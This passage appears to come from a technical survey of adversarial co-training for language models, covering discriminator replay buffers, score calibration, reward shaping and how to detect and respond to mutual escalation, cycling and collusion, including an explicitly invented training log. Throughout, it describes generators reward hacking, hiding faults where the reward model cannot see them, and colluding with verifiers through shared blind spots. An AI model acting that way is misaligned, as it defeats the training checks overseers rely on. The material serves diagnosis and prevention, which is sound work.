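GAPT's schedule didn't remove the extra variation between runs that a discriminator adds. Over three runs, Wu and colleagues found that average harmony was higher with the discriminator, but harmony's standard deviation was also higher, at 0.017 compared with 0.001 without it.

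These schedules are meant to keep the reward informative, but they don't address the class imbalance that made Tango's verifier label everything "incorrect". Fixing that required reweighting the examples.

### Remembering old faults

A discriminator that trains only on the newest outputs can lose the ability to recognize faults that the generator has stopped producing. If an old exploit appears in neither the examples nor the current outputs, its shares p and q are both zero. The ideal score p / (p + q) is then undefined, and no training example keeps the discriminator's actual score for the exploit low. If that score drifts upward, the generator can earn reward by returning to the exploit.

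The usual remedy is a replay buffer, a store of earlier outputs that the discriminator continues to train on. Researchers used such buffers in image generation and simulated control before applying them to language models. VARL has two buffers, each supplying half of every discriminator batch. One holds the most recent outputs that passed the task's check, and the other holds a roughly uniform random sample of all passing outputs since the start of the run.

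Ma and colleagues tested a simpler version, which they call persistent negatives, as an addition to GAD. Their pool stores recent student responses together with the prompts and the teacher's responses. Half of each discriminator batch comes from the pool and half from the current student, and the batch stays the same size. The student still learns only from its own fresh responses. The discriminator's negative examples then have the distribution

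(1 − ρ) × current student + ρ × pool

where ρ is the share taken from the pool, here 0.5.

In the earlier example of a teacher that gives answer A 80% of the time and a student that gives it only 20%, the ideal discriminator scored A above B by 2.77. Now suppose that the pool contains equal numbers of each answer. The mixture is 35% A and 65% B, and the difference becomes

log(0.80 / 0.35) − log(0.20 / 0.65) = 2.01

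Ma and colleagues use this example to show that the pool makes the reward less sensitive to a temporary change in the student. But GRPO would remove the benefit here, because with only two possible scores, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether the gap between them is 2.77 or 2.01.

A pool can change GRPO's update when there are at least three kinds of answer. Ma and colleagues describe a student that switches abruptly from invented answers to refusals. The table gives hypothetical numbers for that case, and its last two columns show the ideal reward, log(teacher's share / share among the negatives).

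| Answer | Teacher | Current student | Pool | Reward without pool | Reward with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 50% | 40% | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Invented | 5% | 1% | 39% | 1.61 | −1.39 |
| Refusal | 25% | 49% | 21% | −0.67 | −0.34 |

With the pool, the invented answer earns the lowest reward. Without the pool, it would earn the highest because the student now gives it less often than the teacher does, and the next updates would make it more common again.

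The pool also introduces a bias. In this example, it discourages invented answers even though the student already gives fewer of them than the teacher. This is useful here, but the pool would also discourage a good behavior that the student had recently overused. The bias disappears if the student stops changing, because the pool then has the same distribution as the fresh responses.

Ma and colleagues prove that a pool makes the learned reward more accurate if it reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias. They assume this condition holds without measuring either quantity. Replay remedies forgetting, but it doesn't necessarily stop cycling. In the xy game, old data would make the spiral widen faster, because a discriminator that responds partly to past values of x corrects its penalty late.

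The experimental results are more encouraging than the theory. Ma and colleagues trained three pairs of runs for each student. Persistent negatives raised GAD's average score across the four test sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points in all six combinations of student and judge, about as much as GAD had gained over fine-tuning. The method also scored higher in all 24 comparisons on individual test sets, but these aren't independent because they share prompts and reference answers.

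The discriminator's accuracy became steadier as well. In one run of 748 updates, its standard deviation fell from 0.087 to 0.068, and the number of times it dropped below 50%, meaning that the discriminator preferred the student's response in most pairs, fell from six to one. But six drops are less than 1% of the updates, so preventing them probably explains little of the gain in quality. The two accuracy curves also come from different students, which may partly explain why one is steadier.

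Ma and colleagues compared the discriminators by having the final version of each score the same responses to 128 prompts. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.80, so the pool had changed which responses scored highest. This doesn't show that the new rankings were better. The paper also doesn't report response lengths, which matters because GAD's students tend to write longer responses than their teacher.

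It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from keeping old faults in the pool. The pool holds 4,096 comparisons from only the last 16 updates, or about 2% of the run. A fault that the student stopped producing 50 updates ago is no longer in the pool, though it may still be in VARL's second buffer. The improvement may come mainly from averaging over recent versions of the student.

### When the scores are almost equal

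If a discriminator gives four responses scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, GRPO turns these into advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 would produce the same advantages.

An error matters more in the narrow group. If the discriminator mistakenly adds 0.02 to the lowest score, the narrow group's scores become 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, with advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update then makes the worst response more likely. In the wide group, the same error changes the lowest advantage only from −1.41 to −1.39.

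In their study of GAD, Cui and colleagues state that if errors can shift each score by up to some amount, the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only when the smallest gap between scores is more than twice that amount. In their GAD run, the spread of scores in about 15% of groups was less than a quarter of the overall spread. Sampling more didn't solve the problem. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, doubling the number of responses per prompt reduced the share of very narrow groups only from 8.0% to 6.8%, and doubling the number of prompts left it almost unchanged.

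The correction has two parts. The first, calibration, adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss. The software sorts the scores in each group and matches them to evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution with the same mean as the group and a standard deviation of 1. For four responses, these targets are 1.15 and 0.32 below the mean, and 0.32 and 1.15 above it. The penalty is the average squared distance between the scores and their targets, multiplied by 0.01.

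The second part changes how the student uses the scores. The software standardizes the scores in each group, raises their absolute values to the power 1.5, restores the signs and standardizes again. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would ordinarily give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The power step changes these to −1.39, −0.27, +0.27 and +1.39, so the best and worst responses count for slightly more and the middle two for less. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41 with or without the power step, so only calibration can keep such small differences from producing large advantages.

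Cui and colleagues tested each part alone with two Qwen2.5 students. The table shows scores on the chat prompts, as judged by Qwen2.5-72B, after one and two passes of adversarial training.

| Training | 3B, one pass | 3B, two passes | 1.5B, one pass | 1.5B, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | 48.44 | 48.52 | 46.05 | 46.37 |
| Calibration only | 47.52 | 49.60 | 46.40 | 47.38 |
| Power step only | 48.88 | 48.95 | 46.44 | 46.69 |
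| Both | 50.19 | 50.27 | 47.36 | 47.70 |

The combination scored highest in every column. Calibration provided most of the gain after two passes, but after one pass, calibration alone lowered the larger student's score. Cui and colleagues attribute this drop to the discriminator still reorganizing its scores. The full method also beat GAD with two Llama students and with a different teacher. It added about 0.1% to the training time.

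The results are better supported than the explanation for them. Because GRPO ignores the overall scale of a group's scores, calibration can help only if real differences between responses grow more than the discriminator's errors do. The penalty also contains no information about which response is better. It spreads the scores out in their existing order, even when that order is wrong or all the responses are equally good.

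Cui and colleagues found that the rankings became more robust to noise. With 10% artificial noise added, the top response kept its place in 91% of groups, compared with 80% for GAD. But this test doesn't measure whether the rankings were correct. Near-ties between the two best responses remained fairly common, falling from 17% of groups to 13%.

The shape of the target seemed to matter. With the power step, the smaller student scored 46.83 when the penalty controlled only the variance, 47.00 with equally spaced targets and 47.36 with the bell curve. These differences are small, so chance could explain some of them.

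VARL avoids the problem more simply by leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The four near-equal scores then give advantages of −0.01, 0, 0 and +0.01, and the generator hardly changes. This prevents small errors from causing large updates, but the generator also learns slowly from small differences that are real. Damani and colleagues didn't compare VARL with a version that kept the division.

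### Limiting and reshaping the reward

A single very high reward can also distort an update. Suppose four responses earn 0, 0.5, 1 and 8. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.73, −0.57, −0.42 and +1.72, so the second-best response becomes less likely. Reward clipping replaces any value beyond a chosen limit with the limit. With a limit of 2, the last reward becomes 2 and the advantages become −1.18, −0.51, +0.17 and +1.52, so the second-best response becomes more likely. But all rewards above the limit become equal, so the generator can't learn which of those responses is best.

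Label smoothing has a similar effect on a discriminator's output. GAPT uses a smoothing value of 0.1 to reduce overfitting. In the standard two-class form, this changes the discriminator's targets from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. An ideal discriminator would then never give a score above 0.95, which limits the otherwise unbounded reward −log(1 − D) to about 3.0.

Another approach is to search for a better way of turning D into a reward. Chirra and colleagues did this using a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. They started with four standard reward functions and had GPT-4.1-mini combine and modify them. For each of the 200 candidates, they trained a new player and measured how closely its behaviour matched an expert's. The best function was

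0.5 × sigmoid(ℓ) × (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

where ℓ is log(p/q). Written in terms of D, this is D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²). The table compares it with GAPT's reward and VARL's.

| D | −log(1 − D), as in GAPT | D, as in VARL | Discovered function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

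The discovered reward function stays between 0 and 1, and is close to 0 for behaviour that the discriminator scores as clearly unlike the expert's. Chirra and colleagues argue that the standard function, −log(1 − D), makes training noisier by giving noticeable rewards to nearly random play.

On Space Invaders, the new function brought the player's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than the best standard function did. It also had the best average results on two other small games and on a set of simulated robots, though its median on the robots was slightly lower than the plain log ratio's. A second search on Space Invaders found functions of nearly the same shape, so the first result wasn't due to chance.

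Which reward function worked best depended on how the researchers regularized the discriminator, meaning how they kept it from fitting its data too closely. The new function beat −log(1 − D) under three regularization schemes but lost under a fourth and with no regularization.

Chirra and colleagues also tested the two factors of their function separately. The factor sigmoid(ℓ) is D, the reward that VARL uses, and it did worse on Space Invaders than either the other factor or the full function. This doesn't show that D is a poor choice for VARL, because the game player earns a reward for every action, while VARL gives its reward once, at the end of an output, and only if the output passes a check.

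The discovered function isn't an obvious choice for text either. If an overpowering discriminator gives every output a D of 0.1 or less, all the rewards are nearly zero and the generator has almost nothing to learn from. Players trained with the function also chose their actions less randomly, which can be useful in a game, but a story generator may need the variety. Chirra and colleagues didn't test the function on language models.

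### What researchers have tested separately

| Measure | Tested separately? | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing both models (GAD) | Yes | Imitating a chatbot |
| Persistent negatives | Yes | Imitating a chatbot |
| Calibration and the power step | Yes, alone and together | Imitating a chatbot |
| Discovered reward function | Yes | Games and simulated robots |
| VARL's preparation, 80% rule, two buffers and undivided advantages | No | Bug fixing, stories and Countdown-Code |
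| GAPT's update schedule and label smoothing | No | Musical accompaniment |

All the separate tests on language models add something to GAD or remove it, and all rely on scores from judge models. The evidence there is strongest for persistent negatives, because Ma and colleagues repeated their runs and used several judges. Cui and colleagues report gains of similar size, but with smaller students, so the two methods can't be ranked, and neither paper combines them.

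VARL and GAPT each introduce several measures at once. Their results show that each combination can work, but not that the 80% rule or the reward threshold helps on its own. Both thresholds also depend on the system. An average reward of 1.0 is meaningful when the reward is −log(1 − D), but VARL's reward can never reach 1.0.

VARL's package also didn't stop story length from swinging when the discriminator read whole stories instead of short descriptions. What the discriminator reads may therefore matter as much as how often it updates.

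## Recognising mutual escalation and responding to it

Mutual escalation is a pattern across checkpoints (saved copies of the two models), so no single score can reveal it. Compare an earlier point in a co-training run with a later one. The run has escalated between them if three conditions hold:

1. The later generator does better against the earlier reward model than the earlier generator did.
2. The later reward model judges the earlier generator's outputs better, by its own training objective, than the earlier reward model did.
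3. Quality, measured by something that neither model trains on, has stalled or fallen.

The first two conditions compare each model with an older opponent because scores against the current opponent can hide the fact that both models are improving. In a zero-sum game, one model's score can rise only if the other's falls. If both improve at the same pace, a discriminator that picks out the human example 75% of the time at the start will still do so at the end.

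Papers mostly use the terms "arms race" or "Red Queen dynamics". Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, trace the second term to a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that organisms must keep adapting to maintain their relative fitness. The hypothesis is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Neither term implies the third condition, since an arms race can also produce better work. The table distinguishes mutual escalation from four similar patterns.

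| Pattern | How newer models do against older opponents | Outside quality |
|---|---|---|
| Useful competition | Both improve | Rises |
| Mutual escalation | Both improve | Stalls or falls |
| Cycling | They beat recent opponents but lose to some older ones | Often fluctuates |
| Collapse | One model gives much the same response to everything | Usually falls |
| Collusion | The generator's reward rises while the reward model gets worse at finding faults | Stalls or falls |

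Collusion does not require a plan, because two models can drift into agreement by making the same mistakes, especially if they started as copies of one model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were consistently higher when it had written that answer itself. The shared shortcuts that Wang and colleagues warn of would also be a form of collusion.

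Mutual escalation requires both models to be learning, so reward hacking against a frozen reward model, like the jump in reward during Hong and colleagues' frozen run, doesn't count. Neither does a brief exploit that the updated reward model then suppresses, like the short rise in hacking during VARL's training.

### How both models can improve while quality falls

The generator can move its faults into parts of its output that the reward model doesn't read. For example, a discriminator that reads only the finished program can get steadily better at recognizing suspicious edits while the reasoning behind the program gets worse. More generally, training a model against a detector can teach the model to hide a behaviour instead of stopping it.

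Faults can go unnoticed even when no text is hidden. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses "blind spot" for the errors that a generator tends to make and its verifier tends to accept. A verifier that catches random errors very well can still miss many of its own generator's errors. The paper also cites evidence that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect.

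A second route to escalation begins when the reward model learns cues that separate the two kinds of output but have little to do with quality. The discriminator in Ma and colleagues' study may have relied on such cues. When the generator drops one mannerism, the discriminator finds another, so both models keep getting better at evading or detecting these cues while the answers don't improve.

*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) includes a small mathematical model of the problem. The model describes an agent that learns alongside a library of written skills, but the same arithmetic applies to a discriminator. Suppose a discriminator receives two independent noisy signals, one about quality and one about style. It would classify 84% of outputs correctly using the quality signal alone. If the style signal is 1.7 times as strong as the quality signal, the best combination of the two raises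 accuracy to 98%.

If the generator then removes the difference in style, the discriminator still gives the style signal the same weight. That signal is now noise, so accuracy falls to 69%, lower than if the discriminator had ignored style from the start. In the paper's own model, the agent's ordinary performance and its fragility rise together throughout training, so the performance curve doesn't reveal the growing fragility.

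A third route is that successfully closing one exploit can shift the pressure to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for 600 steps against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in the response. They tested three values of λ, each with four random seeds.

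| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence predicts correctness (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses, but the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score confident-sounding text higher. The model may also have lost some accuracy because it had less room to work out an answer.

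The usual tests of a corrected reward model can miss this kind of failure because they score a fixed set of responses, while the generator trains on responses it produces itself. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed only on the fixed set can always distinguish success from failure, even if it includes the true quality of every response. They construct four cases that differ only in the generator's starting point. The test results are identical in all four, but training produces a clean improvement in the first, an improvement with a side effect in the second, a harmful shift to a new exploit in the third and an overcorrection in the fourth.

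They also retested a published method for removing length bias. Across all responses on one benchmark, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the second result is the relevant one for training. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting the pressure elsewhere.

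The length-penalty experiment corrected an otherwise frozen reward model only once, so it doesn't demonstrate mutual escalation. But every co-training update is also a correction, and each can introduce a new fault, which a later update may fix. The run escalates if corrections keep producing faults at least as fast as they remove them.

### What co-evolving models have done so far

No published long run of language-model co-training appears to document all three conditions. The nearest case is *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), which trained a code generator and its reward together for six iterations. Scores improved temporarily on MBPP, a benchmark similar to the training problems. On HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, the share solved on the first attempt peaked at 79.9% after the first iteration and fell to 77.1% by the fifth. A comparison run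 without co-evolution scored 79.6% after the fifth iteration, the same as before training.

The decline from the peak amounts to four or five of HumanEval's 164 problems, so it could partly be noise. The co-evolved generator had also moved much further from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 0.082 compared with 0.002. This looks like the third condition, but ordinary drift could explain the results equally well, and they don't show whether each model had become better at beating the other's earlier versions.

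Most of the other evidence comes from self-play, in which one model writes problems and another solves them. This resembles training a generator and its reward model against each other because each model's progress changes what earns the other a reward, though the problem writer isn't a reward model.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran one of the longest such experiments, training 7-billion-parameter models for 200 rounds on theorems in Lean, a language whose compiler checks proofs. The solver worked on 3,323 target problems and on practice problems written for the targets it hadn't yet solved. The model that wrote a practice problem received a reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a problem solved in one of the solver's eight attempts earned 7/8. The reward was zero if the problem was among the easiest 30% or the solver never solved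 it.

When this was the writer's only reward, it learned to produce convoluted problems. More than 80% had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long. In the full system, a third, frozen model also scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity. Without it, the solver got many more solvable problems to train on but made slower progress on the targets. Bailey and colleagues project that the full system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets and the version without the third model 65.5%. This 1.6-point gap is small, given that their projections vary by about 1.1 points depending on the data used.

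Quality therefore lagged but did not fall. Even with the convoluted problems, self-play beat both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version with a frozen problem writer. The Lean compiler probably limited the damage, because the solver couldn't earn any reward with a false proof.

The fall was much steeper when the solver's reward had no outside check. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model both to write short programs and to predict their output. In some runs, the reward for a prediction was the share of 16 sampled predictions that agreed with it. Within about 200 steps, the samples agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong. Accuracy fell from about 14% before training to below 1% by the end. This is closer to collusion than to escalation, because the model earned its reward by agreeing with itself.

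Pu and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With this filter, accuracy reached 67% even when the model was rewarded for agreement. Without it, accuracy collapsed even when the reward came from the program's real output, because the model filled the training data with programs with ambiguous output. They conclude that filtering the data matters more than designing the reward. But the filter works by running the programs, so it is also an outside check.

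*Co-RL* (2026) reduced self-agreement by having a Qwen model and a Llama model supply each other's training labels. Both ended about 22 points more accurate on MATH-500 than models trained on their own majority answers, and both avoided the late collapse. Different models are less likely to share mistakes, but the method does not rule this out.

Cycling is better documented than escalation. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, prove that a question writer's update can be out of date as soon as the solver learns. In their model, a solver of ability φ answers a question of difficulty τ correctly with probability

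1 / (1 + exp(τ − φ))

and the question writer aims for a success rate of 50%. Suppose φ is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.5. The solver succeeds 38% of the time, so the writer makes the questions easier, at 0.4. Meanwhile, the solver's ability rises to 1. It would have answered the old questions correctly 62% of the time, and it answers the new ones correctly 65% of the time. The writer has moved further from its target by following its gradient.

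This gradient reversal occurs when the difficulty lies between the solver's old and new abilities. It can happen without noise and with very small updates to the writer. But the theorem covers only a single update, so it doesn't prove that the two models will cycle forever. A writer that updated several times for each solver update could correct its direction.

Fan and colleagues also reran R-Zero, an existing self-play method, and tested every solver on the questions from every round. New questions were not consistently harder for a given solver, and new solvers did not consistently do better on a given set of questions, as they would have if training had progressed steadily. The third question writer's questions were harder than before, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. When they paired question writers and solvers from corresponding rounds, average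 accuracy was about 44%, with no trend towards 50%. That shortfall is weak evidence of instability, because they measured how often the solver's answers were correct, while R-Zero's reward depends on how often those answers agree with each other.

Cycling didn't stop the models from improving. In results that Fan and colleagues took from earlier work, R-Zero raised average scores on nine benchmarks by 6.9 points across three base models. Their method, DARC, trains the question writer against a fixed measure of difficulty and freezes it before training the solver. DARC raised the average by 10.9 points, but it also uses outside documents, so the stable target may not explain the whole difference.

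*Digital Red Queen* is an example of useful competition. In the programming game Core War, small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A language model with fixed weights wrote and revised the programs, and each new one had to beat its predecessors. The researchers also tested each program against 317 human-written programs. Across 96 separate runs, the average share that it beat or tied with rose over the rounds. This was real progress because the simulator decided every battle, so the programs couldn't win by cheating a judge.

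Two models can also appear to compete when they aren't in a contest. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two teams of language-model agents gather resources and build on a grid, where they could also attack and steal. The researchers kept one team's written rules fixed and had a language model revise the other's over 30 generations to raise that team's score. The correlation between the teams' scores was +0.088, whereas in a zero-sum game it would be −1. The team with the revised rules had learned to build more rather than attack. A real contest developed when the researchers changed that team's objective to its own score minus its opponent's.

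The same researchers tried a game in which all agents share a common pool of money. As the two teams learned to cooperate, one team's score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and the other's from 0.18 to 0.78. Rising scores on both sides therefore aren't a sign of trouble by themselves. These results come from single runs, but the principle applies directly to co-training. Tango's generator and verifier can both succeed at once, so training gives them little incentive to escalate.

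There is also evidence that updating a reward can reduce hacking. *EvoRS* (2026) kept revising its reward system during training on creative writing and role-play. On the writing benchmark, it had the largest gain in quality and was the only method with a lower measured rate of hacking than the original model. On role-play, methods with fixed or partly adapted rewards didn't improve overall quality and showed more hacking.

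The absence of a documented case is weak evidence that escalation is rare. The main published co-training runs use models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters and last from hundreds to a few thousand steps, though some are much shorter. According to *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), which trained for more than 250 steps, R-Zero's reported gains came from 45 steps for the solver and 15 for the question writer. Few papers test old checkpoints against new ones, so escalation could also have gone unnoticed.

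### Checks during training

The most important check is a gold measure that neither model trains on, such as hidden unit tests or human ratings of new outputs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, observes that self-improvement has been strongest where formal checkers supply the signal and weakest where models assess themselves. The gold measure should therefore be as close to a formal check as the task allows. If it has to be another language model, people should also read some of the highest-scoring outputs, because a generator can learn a style that several judge models overrate.

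Developers should report accuracy on the target task separately, because an average across tasks can hide a failure. Pu and colleagues gradually loosened their filter, letting in a growing share of the programs it would otherwise have rejected. When that share rose from 20% to 40%, accuracy on the target task fell from 65% to 0.4%, but an average that included other tasks was still slightly above its starting value.

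Comparing the reward with actual accuracy on the same outputs can give an earlier warning. At a leak of just 5%, the gap between Pu and colleagues' agreement reward and accuracy on the training problems had grown from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy had fallen only from 67.4% to 66.8%.

Testing every saved generator against every saved reward model checks the first two conditions for escalation. Each generator answers the same prompts, and each reward model scores all the answers. The results should be compared as accuracies or rankings, because the scale of a reward model's raw scores can shift during training. With four saved pairs and 500 prompts, this requires 2,000 answers and 8,000 scores.

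Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, made such a table after training controllers for two wind turbines against adversaries that falsified their sensor readings. When each controller trained only against the latest adversary, the table showed that the sixth could no longer handle ordinary sensor noise and the ninth could no longer operate with accurate readings. Neither failure would have appeared in a plot of each controller against its current adversary.

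Here is an invented log of a run that escalates. A generator writes replies to customers, and a discriminator tries to pick out the human reply from each pair. The discriminator cannot see the order records. Every 300 steps, staff check 500 generated replies against those records to get the gold score.

| Step | Discriminator's accuracy on current replies | Generator fools the discriminator from 300 steps earlier | Discriminator's accuracy on replies from 300 steps earlier | Correct replies (gold) | Mean length (words) |
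|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | n/a | n/a | 62% | 142 |
| 300 | 75% | 35% | 82% | 68% | 145 |
| 600 | 76% | 40% | 86% | 66% | 147 |
| 900 | 75% | 46% | 90% | 57% | 146 |

Both scores against earlier opponents rise from step 300 onwards, while the gold score falls by 11 points. The run still looks stable because the discriminator's current accuracy and the mean length hardly change. Human replies often mention a delivery date or a colleague's name, so the generator has learned to invent such details. As the discriminator has become better at spotting implausible inventions, the generator has made them more plausible.

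The two-point drop at step 600 could easily be chance, because with 500 replies at each check the standard error of the difference is about three points. By step 900 the drop is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. A full table for the same invented run gives each discriminator's accuracy on each generator's replies.

| | Discriminator 0 | Discriminator 300 | Discriminator 600 | Discriminator 900 |
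|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 0 | 75% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Generator 300 | 65% | 75% | 86% | 91% |
| Generator 600 | 56% | 60% | 76% | 90% |
| Generator 900 | 50% | 52% | 54% | 75% |

Accuracy rises along every row, so each new discriminator is better than the last against any given generator. Accuracy falls from the top of every column to the bottom, so each new generator is harder to detect. If the run had been cycling, the newest discriminator might have scored only 60% on the first generator's replies. Useful competition would produce the same pattern as this table, so only the gold score shows that this run has gone wrong.

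Length and diversity are easy to track and catch many simple exploits. The best baseline for both is the human or teacher examples, because training is usually meant to change the starting model somewhat. Diversity often falls in self-play even without escalation. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the variety of questions stagnates early in training. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the model's choices became predictable faster when both roles were learning than when the question writer was frozen. Lamparth and colleagues recommend also tracking confidence and sycophancy, since an exploit can move to a feature that nobody has corrected.

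The reward model's accuracy should be measured on fresh outputs it hasn't trained on, because an old test set can miss a new exploit. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* similarly argues for testing a verifier on errors from the generator it checks instead of artificial ones. Reporting a verifier's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers exposes a collapse. When a discriminator's accuracy is near 50%, the gold measure helps distinguish a very good generator from a broken discriminator.

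### What to do when the gold score falls

The first step is to stop updating both models and repeat the gold measurement on new prompts, because noise alone can look like a decline. In one of the grid-world experiments, Kumar, Singh and colleagues rewarded a team only for harming its opponent. When they tested each version of the team's rules in two games, the score peaked at 0.87 and fell to 0.51 by the thirtieth generation. With five games per test, the score finished at 0.83. Selecting rules on noisy results had caused much of the decline.

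If the fall is real, developers should return both models to the checkpoint with the best gold score, which is step 300 in the invented run. Otherwise the generator would face a discriminator trained on outputs it no longer produces. Choosing among many checkpoints tends to favour lucky scores, so developers should measure the final result on a separate set of prompts.

Restarting the same two models on the same data would probably lead to the same result, so developers need to change something, usually by renewing the anchor with information that neither model had. They can collect outputs that the reward model scores highly and the gold measure scores badly, label them, and add them to the reward model's training data. The gold measure then needs fresh outputs, because these have been used for training.

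The right change depends on how the run escalated. In the customer-service example, the discriminator had no way to check whether a detail was true. More human replies wouldn't help much, but giving it the order records would. So would adding a program that rejected any reply contradicting those records. If the discriminator is relying on mannerisms, developers can hide them from it or train it on labels for correctness. If a correction has led the generator to exploit a different weakness, they should test the next correction on the outputs of a generator trained with it.

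Like replay buffers, training against past opponents mainly addresses cycling and forgetting. *Digital Red Queen* defines a cycle as three programs in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Extending the history from one past opponent to ten reduced the number of cycles by 77%. But in an escalating run, the newest models already beat the old ones, so adding old opponents won't make the reward a better measure of quality.

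Training against past opponents doesn't always improve robustness either. In the wind-turbine experiment, training against only the latest adversary produced the most robust controller, ahead of training against a pool of all earlier adversaries. In its worst case, that controller produced 7.9% more power than the standard strategy, while the other two controllers in the final comparison lost 32% and 39%. Quick and colleagues selected it by comparing all the checkpoints, and it did not come from the last one.

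Developers can also change the reward less often. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), evaluators evolve along with the agents they score, but the objective changes only at the boundaries between epochs (fixed stretches of the search). Scores within an epoch are therefore comparable, and each boundary is a natural point for a gold measurement, but an exploit can go uncorrected until the next boundary. If the gold score keeps falling after these changes, the safest choice is to end the run and keep the best checkpoint.
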